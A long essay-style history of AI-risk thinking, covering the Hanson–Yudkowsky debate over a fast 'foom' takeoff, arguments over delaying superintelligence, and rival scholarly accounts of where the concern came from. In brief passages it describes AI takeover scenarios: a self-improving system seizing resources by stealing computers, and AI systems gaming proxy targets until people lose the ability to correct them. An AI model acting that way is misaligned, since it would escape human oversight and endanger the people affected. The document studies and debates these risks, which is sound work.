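In December 2016 Anna Salamon announced on LessWrong that the Center, which had previously presented itself as neutral between causes, would make AI safety its focus. Salamon and her colleagues thought that AI might decide humanity's future and that the field badly needed people who could think clearly about it. They also thought it was more honest to state this aim openly than to keep it private while advertising general training.

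Some members wanted the training to stay neutral. A teacher who hopes students will work on AI has a reason to scrutinize arguments that lead there less than other arguments. People with different priorities might also stay away, depriving the workshops of the participants most likely to notice a mistake. This group was large, since five out of six people in the 2016 survey had chosen a disaster other than AI. Salamon took the objections seriously and wrote a second post about what people had valued in neutrality. She wanted the Center to help people think about AI without handing them conclusions, but its studies had never measured whether participants became better at judging such questions.

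The Center later went quiet, and many respondents to the 2024 survey thought it had closed. In September 2025 Salamon announced that it would offer public workshops again, starting with two pilots, in California that November and in Texas in January 2026.

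## Disagreements inside the community: how fast, and whether to wait

A shared commitment to sound reasoning did not lead everyone in the community to the same view of AI. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the two main contributors to the blog Overcoming Bias, knew the same research on bias and treated probability theory as the standard for rational belief. Both also thought people should have themselves frozen at death. Yet when they debated on the blog in late 2008 how suddenly superintelligence would arrive, neither persuaded the other.

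Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should work out how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about whether a single machine could suddenly and without warning go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent.

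### Hanson's case from past growth

Hanson started from economic history. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum earlier in 2008, he had divided the human past into three eras, each with a fairly steady growth rate.

| Economy | Began | Time to double | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 2 million years ago | About 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | About 10,000 years ago | About 900 years | 7 |
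| Industry | In the past few centuries | About 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

Farming and industry each made growth between 60 and 250 times as fast, while fire, writing and computers didn't change the growth rate of their eras. Hanson thought another such change could be coming, after which the world economy would double every week to every month. Dividing the economy's 15-year doubling time by his own factors of 60 to 250 suggests a slower range, from about three weeks to three months. Either end would still be far faster than anything in history. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the change was already overdue in 2008.

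Hanson expected software copies of human brains to speed up economic growth. An economy that could copy a trained worker as cheaply as a program would not have to wait for people to grow up and go to school, so it would grow very fast even if no copy were smarter than the person it came from. Because many firms would own copies and trade with each other, he expected the whole economy to speed up together.

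Two past transitions are weak evidence for a third, and the foraging figure is based on rough guesses about prehistoric populations. Hanson admitted this, and gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Hanson also cited a small team that had tried to improve itself. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show an audience hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse most people had seen. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

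### Yudkowsky's case for one system

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was extending a trend past the point where its cause would change. Computer chips had improved steadily for decades while the brains of the human engineers designing them stayed the same. He asked what would happen if minds running a million times faster took over the design work. He couldn't say how fast progress would be, but he would be "downright indignant" if it were slower than before.

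He applied the same reasoning to all of history. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, which hardly ever changed how natural selection works. People invented science and writing but couldn't use either to redesign the brain. An AI that understood its own program could improve the program that was making the improvements. This is Good's old argument, with an added explanation of why the past is a poor guide to self-improving AI.

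Yudkowsky also answered the objection that each improvement might be harder than the last. He argued that evolution had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors' brains, and later gains in ability had not taken exponentially longer than earlier ones. This is evidence about the premise that Good left unstated, but it comes from a single lineage of apes and stops at the human level, so it doesn't show how hard further improvements would be.

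He later compared the question to a nuclear reaction. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction grows only if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, that average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few neutrons came out late. If all had come out at once, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same average.

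In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how many further improvements each improvement leads to, on average, when an AI works on its own intelligence. If the number is below one, progress slows to a stop. If it is slightly above one, the world economy speeds up gradually, a view he roughly attributed to Hanson. If it is well above one and the gains come quickly, a single system can pull ahead, for example by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing more computers.

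### The premise on which they split

Both men expected machines to improve machines, but they disagreed about whether one project's improvements would spread to others. If other projects can buy or copy each advance, the leader never gets far ahead, however fast they all improve.

Yudkowsky thought AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned. Two systems with different designs might both form a concept of an apple, but in effect they would store it in different languages. Researchers at the time rarely reused what other people's systems had learned, because they found it easier to start again. Hanson replied that new technologies always begin in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on common standards. He thought an AI would also need an enormous amount of knowledge, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups who share. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect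 human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also wanted different kinds of evidence. Hanson asked for an analysis as detailed as economists' explanations of growth, and he tested Yudkowsky's theory against the historical record. As he understood it, the theory implied that the arrival of human culture should have raised growth much more than farming or industry did, but the three increases looked similar in size. Yudkowsky wrote that it had "never occurred" to him that his view should produce numerical predictions. He thought that when the underlying causes change, people can only reason through the new causes and draw rough conclusions where the argument strongly favors one side. He may be right, but such rough conclusions gave Hanson very little to check.

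### Why two Bayesians did not converge

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior probabilities can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's opinion, because each has to treat that opinion as evidence. Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen extended the argument to less ideal people in *Are Disagreements Honest?* and concluded that honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree. They thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for comments, and he accepted the conclusion.

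The theorem requires common priors, which sharing evidence doesn't provide. Suppose Hanson gives a sudden takeover a 1 percent chance and Yudkowsky gives it 10 percent, and they discover a fact that both consider eleven times as likely if the takeover is coming as if it isn't. Hanson's odds go from 1:99 to 11:99, which is 10 percent. Yudkowsky's go from 1:9 to 11:9, which is 55 percent. Both have followed Bayes' rule, but the gap between them has grown from 9 percentage points to 45. In practice they also couldn't agree on which facts were relevant.

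Hanson and Cowen suspected that most real disagreements persist partly because each person starts out believing they reason better than others. Something like this seems to have happened when Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008. Hanson relied on concepts that many economists had used on many problems, and complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own. Hanson repeated this complaint later in *Foom Debate, Again*. Yudkowsky thought the economists' concepts were superficial in this case. So each had a reason to discount the other's judgement, and neither changed his mind much on learning that the other disagreed.

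Yudkowsky wrote during the debate that stubborn disagreements often come from intuitions that are hard to put into words, professional habits, or an emotional commitment to one answer. He advised people to consider the embarrassing possibilities about themselves and not to psychoanalyse their opponents in public. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject again in person at a trading firm in June 2011. Hanson still argued against a "local" intelligence explosion in his 2016 book on brain copies, which Muehlhauser (2016) quoted at length in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

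### The record up to late 2026

Hanson has been right so far about how advances spread. Several companies have built systems of similar ability, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, wrote that it was unclear who was ahead and that any lead was a matter of months. The systems also learned from a huge body of human writing, much as Hanson predicted when he said an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI worked out how proteins fold after it had already improved itself enormously. But DeepMind's AlphaFold, which can do little else, largely solved that problem in 2020.

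Hanson was wrong when he guessed in 2008 that brain copies would arrive before AI that people design directly. Nobody is close to copying a human brain, and the fairly general learning methods he doubted have done far more than he expected when given huge amounts of data and computing power. Readers of "Foom Debate, Again" discussed why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, which DeepMind's AlphaZero went on to do in 2017.

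AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so the feedback that Yudkowsky described has begun, though people are still part of it. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, few people still think a takeoff could happen literally overnight, because experiments and training take time, but it could happen within months. That is only a small concession to Hanson, because a lead of a few months could still be decisive if the whole takeoff lasts only months.

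The smooth progress of recent years doesn't settle whether AI will later advance suddenly. Fermi's reactor also levelled off after every adjustment until the one that made it self-sustaining. But the same argument could be made after almost any amount of gradual progress, which weakens it.

### The case against waiting

The two also disagreed about testing. Hanson thought projects that took the danger seriously would isolate their machines, test the machines' values and slow down as they neared human-level AI. Yudkowsky answered that a machine's behaviour in tests is a poor guide to how it will behave in very different circumstances. He thought people first needed a mathematics of machines that rewrite themselves, which his institute later worked on. If he was right, everyone building AI should wait for that mathematics.

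Many transhumanists thought that waiting was itself deadly. They had worked out a general argument against caution at an online Extropy Institute summit chaired by the artist and futurist Natasha Vita-More in 2004. They opposed the precautionary principle, which allows governments to restrict an activity that may cause harm before science has established that it does. In *The Proactionary Principle*, Max More objected that people who use the precautionary principle imagine the worst a technology could do and assume that doing without the technology harms nobody. He thought that applying the principle consistently would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

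His alternative puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. People should count the benefits they would lose as carefully as the harms they would avoid, and treat natural and technological risks alike. They should deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and restrict an activity only if the possible harm is both serious and reasonably likely. In the next version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he added advice from research on judgement, such as using disinterested experts and appointing a devil's advocate.

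Most of these rules favour going ahead with superintelligence. Ageing is a proven threat that kills people every day, while death by AI is hypothetical. But More also gave priority to irreversible harms, and extinction is irreversible. He wanted people to learn by acting, which works for pesticides but works badly when a mistake could leave nobody alive to learn from it. The principle is therefore of little use for superintelligence, the issue on which the community most needed guidance.

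### Goertzel's criticism

Ben Goertzel made the argument about AI directly in 2010, the year he stepped down as the Singularity Institute's director of research. People influenced by the institute had left many comments on his blog hoping his project would fail, and one compared building an unproven AI to committing the Holocaust. He replied in an essay that IEET, a transhumanist think tank, also published.

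He attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds an advanced AI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. He said he had never seen a clear argument for it, which was an awkward complaint to make about people who prized rationality. So he put one together himself from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
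2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself too fast for people to stop it.
4. Unless someone has proved the AI safe beforehand, this will very likely produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He argued that human values were probably robust, because they had changed throughout history without collapsing. He thought an AI could improve itself very quickly, but only after it had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected it to reach that level gradually. He agreed that AI might wipe out humanity, but said that showing something is possible is very different from showing it is likely.

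He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. It would depend on current physics, which scientists may revise, and on an exact definition of "safe", which nobody had. He recommended building simple systems such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, studying how they behaved, and then deciding whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity. AI companies have since taken a similar approach with chatbots. The plan depends on his third answer, because people can learn from early systems only if those systems don't quickly get beyond their control, so anyone who sided with Yudkowsky against Hanson had reason to reject it.

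Goertzel ended by turning the moral charge against those who wanted to wait. If people avoided building a beneficial AI because of speculative worries, he wrote, "then you're killing my grandma". The institute's leaders could hardly dismiss this, since they shared the hope behind it. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins its list of points the two men agreed on with the claim that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology can prevent it.

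### One year's delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, out of a population of roughly 8.2 billion. Suppose a superintelligence would stop all these deaths if it worked and kill everyone if it didn't. Suppose also that the risk of failure is 10 percent today, and that a year of safety research would reduce it to 9.5 percent.

| | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today who survive, on average | 0.900 × 8,200 million = 7,380 million | 0.905 × 8,138 million = 7,365 million |
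| Future people who get to live, if survival means a trillion of them | 0.900 × 1 trillion = 900 billion | 0.905 × 1 trillion = 905 billion |

Waiting loses 15 million lives on average if only people now alive count, but gains about five billion if future people count equally. To justify a year's delay for the sake of people now alive, the research would have to cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. With a trillion future people, a reduction of less than a hundredth of a percentage point is enough, and Bostrom's figures in "Astronomical Waste" are vastly larger than a trillion.

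Counting future people doesn't always favour delay, however. If a badly planned pause raised the risk by half a point, it would lose those five billion lives instead of gaining them. The deaths from waiting are also much more certain than the research results. But a superintelligence might take years to cure ageing, or fail to, in which case delay would cause fewer deaths than the table suggests.

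### Bostrom on timing

In 2026, Bostrom argued that developing superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with a fatal heart condition than like Russian roulette. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Suppose a superintelligence that didn't kill everyone led to medicine that held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. The average would then be about 1,400 years. If the probability that superintelligence kills everyone is x, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

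Few people would accept that gamble, because in 97 cases out of 100 everybody dies. The result also depends on the 1,400 years. If the machine added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

A more realistic choice is when to launch. In Bostrom's basic model, safety research keeps reducing the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. The best time to launch is when another year of research would save fewer lives than would be lost by waiting. His formula implies that if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

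That figure is too high because people die too early in the model. To get an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die every year, starting now. That would be about 560,000 deaths a day, over three times his own figure of 170,000. Most people alive are young and will die decades from now. With the actual rate of about 0.76 percent, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 6 percent and much longer optimal delays.

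| Risk today | Best delay at Bostrom's death rate | Best delay at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |

The longer delays in the last column are somewhat overestimated, because the death rate will rise as people now alive grow older. The correction still matters for anyone who reads the paper as a case for hurrying.

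Bostrom extended the model in several ways. Valuing later years less usually favours waiting, and so does caring less about the thousandth year of life than the fiftieth. Giving priority to the old, sick and poor favours speed, because they have less to lose and less time. He also expected safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore recommended being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which meant moving quickly until the system is built, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

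He feared that a clumsy pause would do harm. It might move the work to armies or less careful countries, let computing power build up for a more sudden jump later, or become permanent. He thought the safest kind of pause was for the leading developer to use its own lead to take precautions, but a lead of a few months leaves little time for them. In the earlier paper *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that selfish developers should accept even bigger risks than humanity as a whole should, so better safety techniques might encourage them to launch sooner.

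The paper surprised readers who knew Bostrom for putting future generations first. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called the kind of acceleration he saw in it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's views had changed less than his emphasis. He had noted in 2003 that people who care only about those now alive should want speed as well as safety, and his 2014 book made the same point, as a reading group recorded in *Superintelligence 27*. He told LessWrong readers that he thought caring only about people now alive was a view worth considering, but that he didn't consider it the correct moral view. He had planned an analysis that included future people, but said in a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it "might never get done".

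### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky met online to argue about AI. All four had been prominent on the Extropians' list about 25 years earlier. Mindplex's account of the meeting is by a writer who says he belongs to the transhumanist camp, so it may favor that side.

Max More repeated that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AI could help. Yudkowsky stood by the claim in the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares of MIRI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that nobody understands how today's language models work inside, and that a superintelligence built the same way would kill everyone because it had other uses for their atoms, not because it hated them. He now considers Friendly AI a failed project. Others replied that developers might use today's models to build something easier to understand.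 They also preferred many imperfect layers of protection to the single method he demanded, which would have to work perfectly the first time.

The book calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. In the debate, Yudkowsky said that the United States and China should be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke such a treaty. He would consider humanity's survival a success even if that meant a conventional war. His proposal is far removed from the views of the Extropians, a group he once belonged to, who in 1996 distrusted any state interference.

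Yudkowsky can reach this conclusion without counting future people. If the risk is 99 percent, Bostrom's first calculation gives an average of 14 more years of life with superintelligence and 40 without it. Waiting helps only if research is making progress, and Yudkowsky thinks present methods offer almost no hope of that. He and More could therefore agree completely about the value of a long life and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about the odds. Vita-More told the others that they were not aligned, though they had known each other for decades.

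Bostrom reads even the book as favoring building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The book suggests creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity prepare.

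## Rival accounts of where AI-risk thinking came from

In 1996 Max More and Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the same mailing list and hoped for much the same future. By 2026 Yudkowsky wanted governments to ban the kind of machine that More hoped would help cure ageing. Scholars disagree about what happened in between. Some think concern about AI was a way to carry the transhumanist programme into respectable institutions. Others think people really changed their aims. Others barely mention transhumanists and trace the concern to mathematicians and computer scientists.

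### The same programme under a new name

Mollie Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* (2023) makes the most detailed case for continuity. She calls the effective altruist movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Her account begins in the late 1990s, when the Extropians' politics embarrassed transhumanists who wanted academics and officials to listen to them. In 2002, James Hughes advised transhumanists to stress safety and fairness.

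In Gleiberman's account, transhumanists made two kinds of appeal. First, they presented their technologies as charity. In 2002 the Singularity Institute told donors that the Singularity was the most effective way it knew to turn money into good for the greatest number of people. A few years later the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey argued that curing ageing would add more healthy years than feeding the starving. Second, transhumanists stressed the dangers of the technologies they wanted and offered to protect future generations from them.

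Gleiberman thinks the appeal to danger worked better because it disarmed critics. In what she calls inoculation, people admit the risks of their own project before anyone else does and can then offer to manage them. Officials busy asking how to make superintelligence safe may stop asking whether anyone should build it. Even a sincere researcher who publishes a plan for safe superintelligence makes superintelligence seem more likely and more normal.

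Gleiberman's companion paper, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), uses 4,836 documents to argue that effective altruists had talked to the public about poverty and among themselves about existential risk from the start, so their interest in AI was not sudden. In 2012 William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, wrote approvingly that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk. This is good evidence that leaders welcomed the shift, but it is equally consistent with honest persuasion and with deliberate concealment.

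The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ideas further back, to eugenics. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want to spread through the universe and re-engineer it, and longtermists think our effects on the distant future are among the most important ethical considerations. Torres, a former longtermist, wrote in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the seven form "a single entity extended across time".

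They argue that modern transhumanists took up the early eugenicists' aim with new methods. The early eugenicists tried to change populations over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Some also imagined going beyond the human species altogether, and Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Genetic engineering and other technologies later offered a way to alter people within one generation. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said she had expected a subtle connection between eugenics and AI and was surprised to find a direct one.

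In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres mainly wanted to explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual task. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, they relied on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics. They argue that talk of extinction lets companies call themselves safety organisations while selling unsafe products, and that building a machine that is supposed to do everything is inherently unsafe because nobody can design proper tests for it. This last argument is about engineering and could be right even if their history were wrong.

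### Different futures

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier (2021) doubts that transhumanists ever had a single programme. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, she distinguishes three futures in their writing, which she finds partly in conflict. In the "Promethean" future, free individuals use technology to remake themselves. In the "spontaneous" future, markets put scattered knowledge to use. In the "scalar" future, people add up everyone's interests over the long term and act on the total.

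The distinction fits the documents well. The Extropians had a principle called "Spontaneous Order", while Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" adds up future lives. People who trust the market to find a good future have little use for a plan to slow a technology down, but those who add up future lives may need one. On this view, a transhumanist who moved from the Extropians' position to Bostrom's had changed political philosophy, even if they still hoped for a future with posthumans.

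Ozy Brennan argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the acronym groups people who share premises but disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths, yet they share premises such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. The peasant would learn something from the phrase "liberal democracy", but couldn't use it to predict how anyone votes. Brennan also points out that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

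Torres defines a TESCREAList as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. Such links are easy to find and are weak evidence of what a person believes. The definition would include Robin Hanson, who doubted the intelligence explosion, and Ben Goertzel, who attacked the Singularity Institute's fear of AI as unsupported.

Brennan is less convincing about what divides Torres from the longtermists. At one point Brennan writes that they disagree about facts, such as whether AI could drive us extinct within 30 years, and that "philosophy doesn't really enter into it". But later in the essay Brennan writes that they disagree "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like, which is a question of values. Both kinds of disagreement matter, as they did in the community's own dispute over whether to wait.

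### A line from Turing and Good

Burden and colleagues give organised transhumanism almost no part in their history. They begin with Turing and Good, move to the 2000s, when researchers began to apply decision theory to advanced AI, and then cover the rapid progress of neural networks after 2012. They introduce Yudkowsky as the founder of an institute and Bostrom as a Swedish philosopher, but do not mention the mailing list where the two had argued about AI.

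Their best evidence is how much the argument has changed. Later researchers questioned each part of the case Bostrom made in *Superintelligence*. Ben Garfinkel pointed out that most possible aeroplane designs leave at least one window open, yet engineers build planes with the windows closed. Similarly, the dangers of most possible AI designs may be weak evidence about the designs people will choose.

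Other writers dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capability. In one scenario, companies and governments gradually hand important work to many AI systems trained on imperfect targets, such as reducing reported crime. The systems get better at meeting these targets while actual crime continues, and people slowly lose the ability to correct the systems. A person can find this scenario worrying without wanting a posthuman future.

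### Checking the accounts against the record

None of these writers sets out predictions about old documents, but each account implies some.

| If this account is right | Safety arguments first appeared | Their first audience was | Plans and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Once transhumanists needed a better reputation | Academics, officials and donors | Kept supporting the same technologies |
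| A real change of aims | When particular people changed their minds | Other transhumanists | Moved away from building AI |
| Independent lineage | Before transhumanists organised | Scientists and engineers | Followed progress in computing |

The early dates count against the idea that transhumanists adopted safety as a strategy. In 1998 Bostrom described the machine that makes park benches, and in early 1999 he urged the Extropians' mailing list to give machines good values. He spoke about existential risks in April 2001, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* came out that June. All of this happened before Hughes gave his advice in 2002, and it was aimed mostly at people who already liked the technology. Bostrom wanted academics to take transhumanism seriously as early as 1998, so he had a motive to sound responsible, but arguing with a teenager on a mailing list about whether machines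 need goals was unlikely to impress them.

The 2002 fundraising appeal that Gleiberman quotes is also a problem for her account. A year after *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's institute was still promising donors a solution to cancer, AIDS and world hunger. If the institute had taken up safety to reassure outsiders, one would expect its fundraising to mention safety. Gleiberman can answer, correctly, that warnings of danger became prominent only later, but that would mean the argument existed before it was useful in public.

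The Future of Humanity Institute's early funding supports the same conclusion. Its first big project was on human enhancement, years before it hired anyone to work on AI safety. Human enhancement, an old transhumanist subject, evidently attracted money from respectable funders more easily than superintelligence did. This history also suggests that Burden and colleagues oversimplify when they describe the institute as focused from 2005 on threats from advanced AI, among other big questions.

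The record of plans and spending gives Gleiberman more support. The Singularity Institute was still helping to pay for Goertzel's AI project in 2008. Gleiberman also lists grants from Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, including about $4.7 million for a biotechnology laboratory, $3.0 million for brain mapping and $8.3 million for research on rejuvenation. But these total about $16 million over several years, while the foundation recommended more than $170 million in grants in 2018 alone. Its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is a stronger example, because money given in the name of safety went to the organisation that later set off an industry-wide race with ChatGPT. The grant may have contributed to that race even if the donors did not want it to.

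Holden Karnofsky, who later helped to lead Open Philanthropy, is also hard to fit into a Trojan horse story. He published a critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012, which he would have had little reason to do if he had been quietly promoting its agenda.

Gleiberman's best reply is that the final goal never changed. She quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it, and she takes this as a sign that effective altruists consider bans wrong-headed. Seven years later, Soares and Yudkowsky published a book calling for a worldwide ban. Both may still hope for superintelligence in the distant future. But in 1999 Yudkowsky had planned to move his project abroad to escape regulation, so the call for a ban shows that the movement has changed more than its justification.

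The evidence linking eugenics to AI-risk thinking is mixed. Torres correctly points out that Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, though Bostrom thought evolution was too slow for this to matter before other developments made it irrelevant. That entry and Bostrom's racist message of 1996 support the charge that such ideas circulated among early AI-risk thinkers. They don't show that the argument about AI depends on those ideas, because the danger it describes doesn't depend on human IQ.

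The worry about AI began, in one respect, as a break with that tradition. Gebru and Torres object to people who rank minds by intelligence and want superior ones to replace the rest. That describes Yudkowsky in 1998 quite well, but he began to fear AI only when he gave up the idea that smarter minds are better. In the live discussion, Torres acknowledges that Yudkowsky's views changed in the early 2000s.

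Burden and colleagues are right that the argument is older than the Extropians. But the people who organised around it had met through transhumanist mailing lists, and some of their first funding and audiences came from the same movement. Histories that leave this out explain where the premises came from, but not why a small group in California and Oxford acted on them when most computer scientists didn't.

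### Scholarship of 2025 and 2026

In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) drew partly on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism, and on 15 more about AI safety. They reject the view that effective altruists betrayed their principles when they turned from poverty to AI. They found an unresolved disagreement between people who hope for sudden technological breakthroughs and people who expect steady, expert-led progress.

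Their interviewees also criticised their own side. One said that none of the main advocates of the movement's causes had a professional background in them, and gave Yudkowsky, who dropped out of high school, as an example. Gleiberman had avoided interviews because she reasonably expected members to be less candid with a researcher than with each other online, but these interviewees volunteered unflattering things.

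Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on the work of Gebru and Torres. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent, overtaking the share about ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it a central topic. Silva and Oduro conclude that safety researchers overlook anti-Black racism because of their field's intellectual roots.

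Part of this result comes from their definitions. They put each paper in exactly one category, and defined ethics as the study of harms such as discrimination, and safety as the study of dangers such as misuse and loss of control, so a paper mainly about racism would almost always count as ethics. Another of their findings avoids much of this problem. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety, so researchers in the two fields do describe harm differently. Showing that eugenics is the cause would require ruling out simpler explanations, such as a division of labour between researchers with different training.

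Silva and Oduro also draw on 2023 work by Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning a network of researchers who share methods and a concern with long-term and catastrophic risks, and whose funding sources overlap. The community grew up mainly outside universities and has its own vocabulary. This description doesn't depend on members' intellectual ancestry, so a young researcher who has never heard of the Extropians can belong to the community and pick up its habits of thought.

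### When an origin counts against a belief

The position paper *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres, as well as Ahmed and colleagues, among works that contest the "motivations, incentives, values, and scientific standing" of claims about AGI. A claim made from bad motives can still have good scientific standing. Disputes about the history of AI risk often mix up who held the ideas, why they held them, and whether the ideas are true. Membership lists and old messages can largely establish who held the ideas. Evidence of why they held them is harder to get, and judging whether the ideas are true requires examining machines and arguments.

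Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, but the origin of someone's belief can affect whether that belief counts as evidence. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and then learns that Tom, whom she respects, expects one. If people like Tom are three times as likely to expect a catastrophe when one is coming as when it isn't, her odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25 percent. She then learns that Tom grew up on stories about the end of the world and would have expected a catastrophe whether or not one was coming. His opinion no longer counts as evidence, so she should return to 10 percent. She has no reason to go lower, because a bad source for a belief isn't evidence that the belief is false.

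Shared origins matter in a similar way. If a second person, just as reliable as Maya first thought Tom was, had reached the same view independently, her odds would have risen to 9:9, or 50 percent. If that person had learned it from Tom, she should have stayed at 25 percent. Many people who worry about AI learned the argument from the same few essays, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had each reached it independently. For someone deciding what to believe, this is the most useful point in the work on networks and epistemic communities.

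Tom's childhood matters much less if Maya can check his reasoning herself. The logic of Good's argument doesn't depend on who wrote it down. But some premises, such as how quickly a machine could improve itself, are hard to check, so people rely on judgement that their hopes and fears can distort. Where an idea comes from may also influence which dangers people look for. People who had spent years imagining superintelligence were likely to study its risks before unfair loan decisions.

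Torres suggests that transhumanists were atheists who invented a substitute for religion, with AGI as either God or a demon. Even if this is true, it doesn't help anyone decide between More's view and Yudkowsky's, because it explains the hope for paradise and the fear of doom equally well. Wishful thinking is also a poor explanation for Yudkowsky's change of mind, since he had badly wanted superintelligence to be safe. A critic could answer that saving the world is an attractive role and that fear brought in donations.

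Brennan makes the same kind of argument against Torres, tracing the whole critique to "a complete rejection of technological progress". Torres has called for slowing or halting innovation, but that doesn't make the history of TESCREAL wrong.

Knowing where an argument came from is more useful for finding the values it takes for granted. Gleiberman argues that anyone who defines what it means for the future to go wrong has also defined what it means to go right. A clear example is the posthuman clause in Bostrom's first definition of existential risk, which readers know to look for if they know that a transhumanist wrote the definition.
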